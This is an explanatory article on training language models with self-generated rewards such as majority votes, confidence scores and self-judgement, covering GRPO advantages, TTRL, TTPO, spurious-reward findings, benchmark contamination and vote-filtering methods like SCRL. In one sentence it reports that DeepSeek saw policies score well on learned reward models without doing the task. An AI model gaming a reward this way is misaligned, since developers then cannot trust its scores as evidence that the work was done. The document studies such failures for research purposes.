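# Selecting which sampled answers to train on when a language model generates its own rewards

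## How a language model is trained on rewards it gives itself

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. AI developers use it to improve how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reason through problems. The reward usually comes from outside the model, either from a person who rates the response or from a program that compares it with a known correct answer. Researchers have also tried self-generated, or intrinsic, rewards, which come from the model's own output. For example, they sample many answers to one question and reward whichever answer appears most often.

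This training needs questions but no answer key, which saves the cost of producing one, and in principle it can use questions nobody has answered. The risk is that a reward computed from the model's own output favours whatever the model already tends to produce, and a confident mistake can receive as high a reward as a confident correct answer. Much of the research therefore concerns selection, meaning any rule that keeps, drops or weights sampled answers, or whole questions, before the model trains on them.

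### The training loop

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses. One complete response, with its reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout, and all the rollouts for one prompt in one training step form a group.

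Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, describe self-rewarded training as a repeating cycle: sample a group of rollouts from the current policy, estimate a reward for each, and update the policy. The update needs one more ingredient, because a raw reward of, say, 0.6 means little until one knows what the other rollouts scored. The usual method for making that comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It turns the reward r_i of rollout i into an advantage A_i by comparing it with the rest of a group of G rollouts:

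A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The update raises the probability of a rollout if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when a mistake at the end of sound reasoning makes the advantage negative, the update lowers the probability of the correct steps too.

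An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. It keeps two limits on the size of each step, neither of which depends on whether the reward was correct. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model.

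Advantages depend only on differences in reward within a group. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts score alike. Some developers drop the division for that reason, but this weakens the signal from hard questions on which only a few rollouts succeed.

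*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. That comes to more than five million rollouts, too many for people to grade one by one.

### Answer keys and where they run out

DeepSeek graded its model's answers with a rule instead of human raters. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses a checking function in place of the earlier reward model, a separate network trained to predict human ratings. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a program compiles the model's code and runs it against prepared tests. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning training because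 it had seen policies score well on such models without doing the task. With the rule-based reward, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The checking is automatic, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task still needs its own answer, test suite or other standard, and that these are expensive to write in expert fields. Essays and open-ended questions pose a harder problem because several different responses may be good and no rule separates them from the bad ones. DeepSeek acknowledged this problem with writing. Where it lacked a reliable reward signal, it relied on human-written training data and ran reinforcement learning for only some hundreds of steps.

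One reason researchers give for studying self-generated rewards is that people cannot check the answers to some tasks. Yang and colleagues note that when a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. More money for annotation would not solve this. However, the experiments mostly use mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers withhold during training but need in order to measure whether accuracy has risen. The evidence about tasks that people cannot check is therefore largely indirect.

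### Origins

Training a language model on its own reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out reasoning for thousands of questions, kept only the reasoning that reached the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues observed that this filtering approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the method still required known correct answers. Later that year, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement.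 It used a technique from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which sampled many lines of reasoning and took the most frequent answer, but only to answer questions, not to train the model. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 lines of reasoning per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on every line that reached the most frequent answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both scores were measured by sampling several answers to each test problem and taking the most frequent one.

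In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that training "superhuman agents" would require superhuman feedback, which human ratings cannot supply, and that a separate, fixed reward model does not improve along with the policy. They had Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, write several responses to each instruction and then score them itself. The best- and worst-scored responses became training pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following leaderboard that also uses a language model as the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reported that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics and tried having the model judge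 individual steps of a solution instead.

### Agreement, confidence and self-judgement

Tan and colleagues sort the current methods by where the reward comes from: agreement among the rollouts, the policy's confidence, or a judging step.

The agreement reward is the simplest. A program extracts the final answer a_i from each rollout in the group, finds the most frequent answer â, and sets

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and r_i = 0 otherwise.

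The winning answer serves as a pseudo-label, which means training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. The best-known example is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which feeds this reward into GRPO on unlabelled test questions. Researchers call this a majority vote, but the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them. Voting also requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic and multiple choice but fails on free text, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes.

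Confidence rewards skip the counting and use the probabilities the model assigned while writing. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a method called Intuitor on a quantity named self-certainty. For a rollout o with |o| tokens it is

self-certainty(o) = (1/|o|) · Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t)

where p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, U is the uniform distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The score is zero if the model spreads its probability evenly and grows as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. Intuitor puts this number where the correctness reward would go in the GRPO formula and changes nothing else.

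Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems using several different rewards. The untrained model scored 54.4% on the MATH500 test set. Training with the answer key raised this to 63.6%, as did training with a vote, while Intuitor, which rewards the model's confidence, raised it to 61.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model reached 15.3% after training with Intuitor but 8.5% after training with the answer key, slightly below its starting score. In this one small model, rewarding confidence therefore worked nearly as well as using the answer key on mathematics and better on programming. Their result for the still smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B was a rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the untrained model had been producing repetitive text, and much of the gain probably came from ending that repetition.

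A closely related reward is the negative entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the model is more confident about the next token. Some versions sum over every token in the rollout, others use the log-probability of the whole sampled sequence, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a baseline that uses only the tokens of the final answer. Yang and colleagues state that for such rewards to help, the model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand.

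In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) connect confidence to majority voting. They start from the probability that two independently sampled responses are identical, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses. This sum is largest when one response has all the probability. They reason that majority voting also pushes probability toward a single response, so they replace the vote by rewarding each response with its own probability. They call the method reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC). The parallel is inexact because a vote compares only final answers, so two responses that reach the same answer in different words agree in a vote but count as different in the formula.

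The reported gains for RLSC are large. With 16 samples per question and at most 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain is from four problems to eight out of thirty, and those thirty were also the training questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model often failed to function properly under their evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from repaired output rather than better reasoning, as with Intuitor's smallest model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

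Self-judgement, the last of the three sources of reward, is the only one in which the model reads a finished response and judges it. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the question, the available evidence and one proposed response, and judges whether the response is correct. The reward is 1 if it outputs "Yes" and 0 otherwise. Freezing the copy keeps the standard from shifting during training, but it gives up the improving judge that Yuan and colleagues wanted.

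Judging applies to the widest range of tasks, since it does not require answers that match. On open-ended medical and research questions, *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts did nearly as well as the same model trained on verdicts from much larger ones, including Qwen3-30B. When a larger model is the judge, the reward no longer comes from the policy. *JURY-RL* (2026) says that outside judges reduce self-confirmation but cost more to run, are sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt, and can pass their own biases into training. A model judging itself avoids the cost of a larger judge but may well miss its own errors. Tan and colleagues found that judge-based rewards were less tied to the policy's answers overall than votes were, but could still be closely tied to them on wrong rollouts.

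### A group of sixteen rollouts

Suppose the policy produces 16 rollouts for one mathematics problem. Six end in answer A, which is wrong, and five end in B, which is correct. Three end in C, one in D and one in E, all wrong. A becomes the pseudo-label because it has the most votes.

The six A rollouts each get a reward of 1 and the other ten get 0. The mean reward is 6/16, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each A rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and every other rollout has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 16, as in the formula given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by 15 instead gives advantages of +1.25 and −0.75.

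The same 16 rollouts would produce a very different update if they were scored with an answer key. The table compares the two cases and also includes a softer form of agreement, which Tan and colleagues call the frequency reward. This reward is the fraction of the group that shares the rollout's answer.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, answer key | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, frequency reward |
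|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | −0.67 | +1.29 | +0.88 |
| B (correct) | 5 | +1.48 | −0.77 | +0.29 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | −0.67 | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| D (wrong) | 1 | −0.67 | −0.77 | −2.06 |
| E (wrong) | 1 | −0.67 | −0.77 | −2.06 |

Under the vote, 11 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Six are false positives, rewards given to a wrong answer, and five are false negatives, rewards withheld from a correct one. Half of the rollouts that the update makes less likely are B, and the formula treats them exactly like the stray answers D and E. At the next step, the policy is more likely to produce A, so A is more likely to win again. Over many steps, this can lead to collapse, in which the self-generated reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls.

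The frequency reward does less damage here because it gives B a small push upwards, though it still gives A a larger one. Tan and colleagues prove that the frequency reward has a smaller average error than the vote whenever the vote is wrong and the correct answer comes second, as it does in this group. We can't work out the effect of a confidence reward from the counts, because it depends on the token probabilities inside each rollout.

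### Where selection can act

The earliest intervention is to filter the prompts. The vote share of A, the fraction of the group that gives it, is 37.5%, and the vote margin between A and B is one rollout in sixteen, or 6.25%. A rule that required a vote share of one half would discard the question, so the question would not change the model's probability of giving A or B. Huang and colleagues used a similar filter when they had their model invent new questions, keeping only those on which its sampled answers agreed strongly.

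A rule can also keep the prompt but choose the pseudo-label by something other than the raw vote count, or abstain, giving no positive reward because the label looks unreliable. Training can still use the question when the rule abstains. For example, it could give A no reward but still penalize D and E, because an answer with a single vote is probably wrong.

Selection decides which of the sixteen rollouts enter the update. Huang and colleagues' method would keep the six A rollouts as training text and discard the other ten. The B rollouts then receive no explicit penalty, but making A more likely still makes the alternatives less likely, because probabilities sum to one. Under GRPO, dropping rollouts also changes the advantages of those that remain, because the group's mean and standard deviation change. If a rule removes the obviously bad answers C, D and E as noise before computing advantages,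 eleven rollouts remain, and the penalty on each rollout with the correct answer, B, grows from −0.77 to about −1.10.

Finally, a developer can adjust the weight on the update. A developer who distrusts a 37.5% vote might shrink its effect by multiplying by 0.375, but this works only after the rewards are normalised. Multiplying every reward in the group by 0.375 before then leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Multiplying the advantages themselves reduces the push towards A from +1.29 to about +0.48.

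## The case for training on every sampled answer

The majority vote gave 11 of the sixteen rollouts the wrong reward. TTRL trains on every question, however weak the agreement, including ones like this that a cautious developer might discard. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from this method on most of the models and tests they tried. If those gains are real and general, a reliability filter throws away questions that the model could have learned from.

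### How TTRL works

TTRL applies the majority-vote reward to unlabelled test questions. For each question, it takes the vote over 64 rollouts but uses only 32 of them in the GRPO update. It repeats the vote with answers from the updated policy the next time the question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

Strictly speaking, TTRL does not train on every sampled answer, because Zuo and colleagues leave out half of the rollouts to save computation. But they never check whether a vote is reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that go wrong by chance, because the sample missed the policy's most likely answer, from votes that go wrong because that answer is incorrect. Voting with more rollouts makes the chance errors rarer, but if the most likely answer is incorrect, it only makes the vote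 pick that answer more consistently.

### Results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, MATH500, GPQA and 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The table gives the average percentage accuracy of a single response before and after training. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
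| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

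A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its original votes were. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above the accuracy that voting over 16 answers had given before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, since the votes improve as the policy improves. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 with the true answers instead of the votes, its accuracy rose only slightly higher. Training that model on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others, so it had not simply memorised its own majority answers.

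The gains were smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH500 by difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They conclude that the method fails if the model knows too little about the task to begin with. Some runs on AIME 2024 also failed because of an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size.

### Why a wrong label can still give correct rewards

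On AIME 2024, most of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the start of training, which makes the large gain there puzzling. Zuo and colleagues explain it with what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still produces the correct reward. An answer key would give a rollout with a wrong answer a reward of 0. The vote also gives it 0 if its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even when the pseudo-label is also wrong.

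We can put this in a formula. Let m be the fraction of rollouts that give the winning answer and c the fraction that give the correct one. If the vote is right, every reward is right. If the vote is wrong, then

reward accuracy = 1 − m − c

because the only mistakes are the rewards given to the winning answer and the rewards withheld from the correct one. Reward accuracy therefore stays high if the model scatters its rollouts over many different wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this on AIME 2024, where its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. At the start of training 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same pattern in a method that gives the model its voting rewards as messages in the prompt: 16.56% of the labels and 71.71% of the rewards were correct on AIME 2024.

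The argument can fail, as it does for the group of sixteen. Answer A wins with six votes and the correct answer, B, has five, so only the five rollouts that gave C, D or E get the correct reward, and reward accuracy is 5/16. If the wrong winner had three votes, the correct answer one, and the other twelve rollouts various wrong answers, reward accuracy would be 75%. The argument therefore works when the model's answers are widely scattered, but not when most of them are split between the correct answer and a single wrong one.

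Reward accuracy also overstates how useful the rewards are for training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered AIME questions correctly 12.9% of the time, so a rule that gave every rollout 0 would be right about 87% of the time, yet the model would learn nothing from it. An accuracy of 92% is a modest improvement on that. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the update reinforces only rollouts with a wrong answer, no matter how many of the zero rewards are correct, and GRPO reinforces each of those rollouts more strongly when there are few of them.

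A simpler explanation for much of the AIME gain may be that training brought single answers up to the accuracy of the original vote. Before training, the vote was right on 37% of the questions, while a single answer was right on only 12.9%. On the questions the vote got right, it rewarded the same answers an answer key would. Matching the original vote would raise single-answer accuracy to 37%, compared with the final figure of 40.2%.

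Training on questions where the vote is correct may also improve accuracy on questions where it is wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of its labels wrong. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, because both depend on the same model parameters. The wrongly labelled questions fell behind later. However, the proof of this effect assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, which is false when the vote is wrong because the policy gives a wrong answer a higher probability.

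Yang, Zhu and colleagues also distinguish wrong labels that the model never produces, which waste rollouts, from wrong labels that it does produce, which training reinforces. A wrong majority vote is always the harmful kind, since the model has just produced it several times. Experiments that insert arbitrary wrong labels can therefore understate the risk of self-generated rewards.

How much label noise training can tolerate depends heavily on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even when many labels were wrong. Llama did worse on mathematics once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems, which it had probably seen little of before. They attribute the difference to what the model learned beforehand, because a small Llama model could also learn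 from noisy and self-generated rewards after they trained it on written-out reasoning. Their test was easier than real label-free training, though, because they had used the true answers to remove questions that the model always or never solved. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less encouraging results. With 50% label noise, accuracy stayed clearly below that of training on clean data, and none of five newer algorithms did better than GRPO.

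### Penalising the answers that lose the vote

A wrong vote does its damage mainly by rewarding the winning answer, so Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, treat the winning and losing rollouts differently. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions from AIME 2026, the pseudo-label was wrong for about 85% of them. Even when it was wrong, about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with it were wrong as well. On such questions a penalty for disagreeing is usually deserved, but a reward for agreeing never is. (In the group of sixteen, only half of the penalties would be deserved.)

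Their method, test-time policy optimisation (TTPO), keeps GRPO's penalty for rollouts that disagree with the winning answer. For those that agree, it replaces the reward with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. The copy is the model before TTPO training, run in "thinking mode", a setting in which Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, and its prompt includes the winning answer. At each token of an agreeing rollout, training moves the policy's next-token probabilities towards those of the copy. If the winning answer is wrong, the copy's prompt still contains the same answer that the rollout reached, so the copy is unlikely to push the policy towards a different one. According to Wang and colleagues, the policy mostly learns more careful reasoning from the copy.

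Wang and colleagues compared TTPO with self-distillation that used the true answers, on five mathematics competitions. TTPO averaged 40.1% against 39.7% with Qwen3-1.7B, 58.6% against 58.4% with the 4B model, and 62.6% against 61.7% with the 8B model. TTPO therefore matched the labelled method without using labels, but the margins are too small to show that it is better. The methods also differed in how much they trained on, since TTPO sampled 64 rollouts per question and trained on eight, while the labelled method trained on one. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which a developer without an answer key could not identify.

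Another test suggests that including the pseudo-label in the copy's prompt contributed little to the distillation. Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.8% on AIME 2026 before training and 46.5% after TTPO. When Wang and colleagues left the pseudo-label out of the prompt, the trained model still scored 45.8%, though the vote continued to decide which rollouts to imitate and which to penalise. In a similar experiment, they instead applied GRPO to the rollouts that agreed with the vote, as TTRL does, and distillation to the rest, and accuracy was only 37.2%.

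TTPO is therefore good evidence for learning from questions with unreliable votes, but not for rewarding whichever answer wins. It also selects which rollouts to train on, using the four shortest that agree with the winning answer and the four shortest that disagree. Choosing them randomly instead of by length lowered the AIME score from 46.5% to 45.0%.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

A more basic objection to TTRL's results is that some models improve under almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH500. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded rollouts for matching the true answer, by 27.1 when they rewarded them for matching the majority vote, and by 21.4 when they rewarded them at random. They also built a training set from questions on which the model's majority vote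 was wrong, and rewarded only the rollouts that matched that wrong answer. Every label was therefore wrong, which is the worst case for TTRL, but accuracy still rose by 24.1 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards partly to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move. Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so on their own they don't favour any behaviour. But clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and its net effect is to strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code, and the solutions with code were more often correct. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

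In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the effect to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, so three of TTRL's four benchmarks are suspect for this model. Memorised answers could also make its votes more accurate than they would be on new questions.

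Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards, which measured how close an answer came to the true value, produced steady improvement. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a wrong majority vote, gave small and unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers in Qwen involved in the switch from reasoning to recall. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training questions that it describes as free of contamination. The model could still have memorised the test questions, though, and clipping and memory could both play a part.

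Some of the gains may not involve reasoning or memory. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did, so training may have taught the models little more than to write answers in the expected format. TTRL's results give some support to this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH500 problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Training cut its average response to the easy problems from 2,339 tokens to 624, so it probably learned, among other things, to leave out unnecessary text.

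Majority votes may still carry information, but a gain on Qwen2.5-Math can show this only if the same experiment includes a random reward for comparison, as the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. On MATH500, training on majority votes raised the score by 27.1 points and training on random rewards raised it by 21.4, so by this comparison the vote added 5.7 points.

Model families other than Qwen give a fairer test because random rewards rarely help them. Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models, with Llama 3 models and OLMo2 as controls, and found consistent gains on Qwen but, with few exceptions, none on the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on Llama, as well as gains of 5 to 10 points on MATH500 for two Mistral models and one DeepSeek model. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) also ran TTRL and saw Llama 3.2 3B rise from 40.8% to 51.0% on MATH500. Differences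 in prompts or training settings may explain the conflict, since TTRL is sensitive to its settings. Better formatting could account for some of the Llama gains, but they are still harder to dismiss than the Qwen gains.

Recent competitions avoid the problem of memorised answers. Wang and colleagues ran plain TTRL on AIME 2026 and the 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, both held after the release of the Qwen3 models they trained. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.3 points in every case. These models had already been trained extensively in reasoning and had less room to improve, and the scores again come from each run's best checkpoint. Still, the unfiltered vote seems to help a little on new questions, though much less than the 27-point gain on AIME 2024 suggests.

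## The case for withholding reward when agreement is weak

Several research groups argue that an answer with a small share of the votes, or a narrow lead, should earn no positive reward. Their reason is that under GRPO, a rollout that agrees with the vote is reinforced more strongly when fewer other rollouts agree with it. The defence of unfiltered voting rests largely on how many rewards are correct, but the effect of those rewards on training also depends on the size of each update.

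### How GRPO amplifies a weak vote

Suppose that a fraction f of the group gives the winning answer and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so each winning rollout has the advantage

A⁺ = (1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f) / f)

and each of the others has −√(f / (1 − f)). Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, use this formula to explain why weak votes are dangerous. The table works it out for a group of sixteen. The last column multiplies the advantage of a winning rollout by the number of winning rollouts.

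| Votes for the winner | f | Advantage of each winning rollout | Advantage of each other rollout | Total push towards the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 3/8 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 1/2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 7/8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |

When GRPO samples sixteen rollouts, each one that wins with two votes gets seven times the push of one that wins with fourteen, although its answer is much less likely to be correct. Weak votes don't dominate training, because two votes push the policy less in total than eight do. But GRPO does not discount weak votes for being unreliable, and two votes carry the same total weight as fourteen. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes this worse, raising the total push of a two-vote winner from 44% to 66% of an eight-vote winner's.

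In *Hi-TTRL*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems with TTRL. They sorted the groups by vote share and used the answer key to find wrong rollouts that had received a positive advantage. Groups with a vote share below one quarter had both the largest positive advantages and the highest rate of wrongly rewarded rollouts. Groups with a share of at least three quarters had almost no wrongly rewarded rollouts, but their positive advantages were small, so the model had little left to learn from them. Weak votes were common early in training, and votes gradually became stronger.

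That shift towards agreement is not always a good sign. Xu and colleagues saw it again when they trained the same model on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that draws heavily on physics. The majority-vote reward approached 1 while true accuracy fell almost to 0, because nearly all the model's sampled answers agreed on wrong results. A rule based on agreement has to reject a wrong answer early in training, while agreement on it is still weak, because the same answer will pass later.

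### Selective rewards and penalties

Yan and colleagues built selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL) around this idea. Like TTRL, it labels each question using all of its rollouts (32 or 64 for SCRL) and trains on half of them.

The method gives the most frequent answer a positive pseudo-label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and its margin over the runner-up exceeds 0.125. Otherwise, the method abstains. The share threshold also limits the inflation in the table. With rewards of 1 and 0, a vote share of 0.375 gives an advantage of 1.29, and larger shares give smaller advantages.

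If SCRL only abstained, the model would learn nothing from many hard questions. Yan and colleagues reason that when votes are scattered, a wrong answer is easier to recognise than a correct one, so SCRL also assigns negative labels. An answer gets one if its vote share is below 0.125 and its entropy is at least the group average. An answer's entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, averaged over the tokens in each rollout and then over all rollouts that gave the answer.

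The entropy test is meant to protect correct answers that the model rarely finds. In Qwen2.5-3B's first rollouts on AIME 2024, correct answers had an average entropy of 0.208 and wrong ones 0.288, so a rare answer with low entropy is more likely to be right. The gap was much smaller on MATH500, where the averages were 0.245 and 0.272.

SCRL then combines the labels into one reward. Let p(a) be the vote share of answer a, H(a) its entropy and H̄ the average entropy of the group. The reward for a rollout with answer a is

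R = s(a) − 0.1 · (H(a) − H̄)

where s(a) is p(a) for the positive label, p(a) − 0.125 for a negative label, and 0 for any other answer. A strong majority therefore earns more than a bare one, and the penalty is largest for the rarest answers. The entropy term applies to every rollout, including those on questions where the method abstains.

In the group of sixteen from the first section, the wrong answer A just meets the required share, but it leads the correct answer, B, by only one vote (0.0625), so SCRL gives no answer a positive label. C has three votes, too many for a negative label. D and E have one vote each and get negative labels only if their entropy is at or above average.

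Suppose both do. Ignoring the small entropy term, D and E each earn −0.0625 and the other fourteen rollouts earn 0. The GRPO advantages are then −2.65 for D and E and +0.38 for the rest. The wrong answer A is still slightly reinforced, because the penalties lower the mean against which GRPO compares every reward. But each B rollout is reinforced as much as each A rollout, whereas the majority vote would have rewarded A and penalised B.

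The outcome is different if D and E both have below-average entropy. No answer then has a label, so the reward consists only of the entropy term. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1 and turns even slight differences in entropy into full-sized advantages. The update therefore rewards confidence. If the model wrote its A rollouts more confidently than the rest, SCRL reinforces A, a weak majority, despite withholding its label.

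### Which parts of the method matter

Yan and colleagues removed the parts of SCRL one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-3B, sampling 32 rollouts per question and training on 16. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single response, with the untrained model and plain TTRL for comparison.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
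| SCRL, every majority gets a positive label | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| SCRL, no negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| SCRL, negative labels without the entropy test | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| SCRL, fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1 | 39.8 |

Selective labelling more than doubled accuracy on AIME 2025, where the model is nearly always wrong, but made no real difference on AMC. Yan and colleagues suggest that when a model is right fairly often, strict thresholds reject good labels along with bad ones. The gain on AIME 2025 conflicts with the "lucky hit" argument, by which the hardest questions should need the filter least because the model's answers to them are the most scattered. It suggests that the few wrong rollouts with large positive advantages mattered more than the many wrong rollouts that correctly received zero reward.

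The negative labels mattered even more. Without them, SCRL did worse than TTRL on both tests, and slightly worse than the untrained model on AIME 2025. Withholding reward from weak majorities therefore hurt performance in this experiment unless the model had something else to learn from. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of positive signals on hard questions. Another possible cause, based on the reward formula, is that without negative labels the model trains on entropy alone for every question on which the method abstains.

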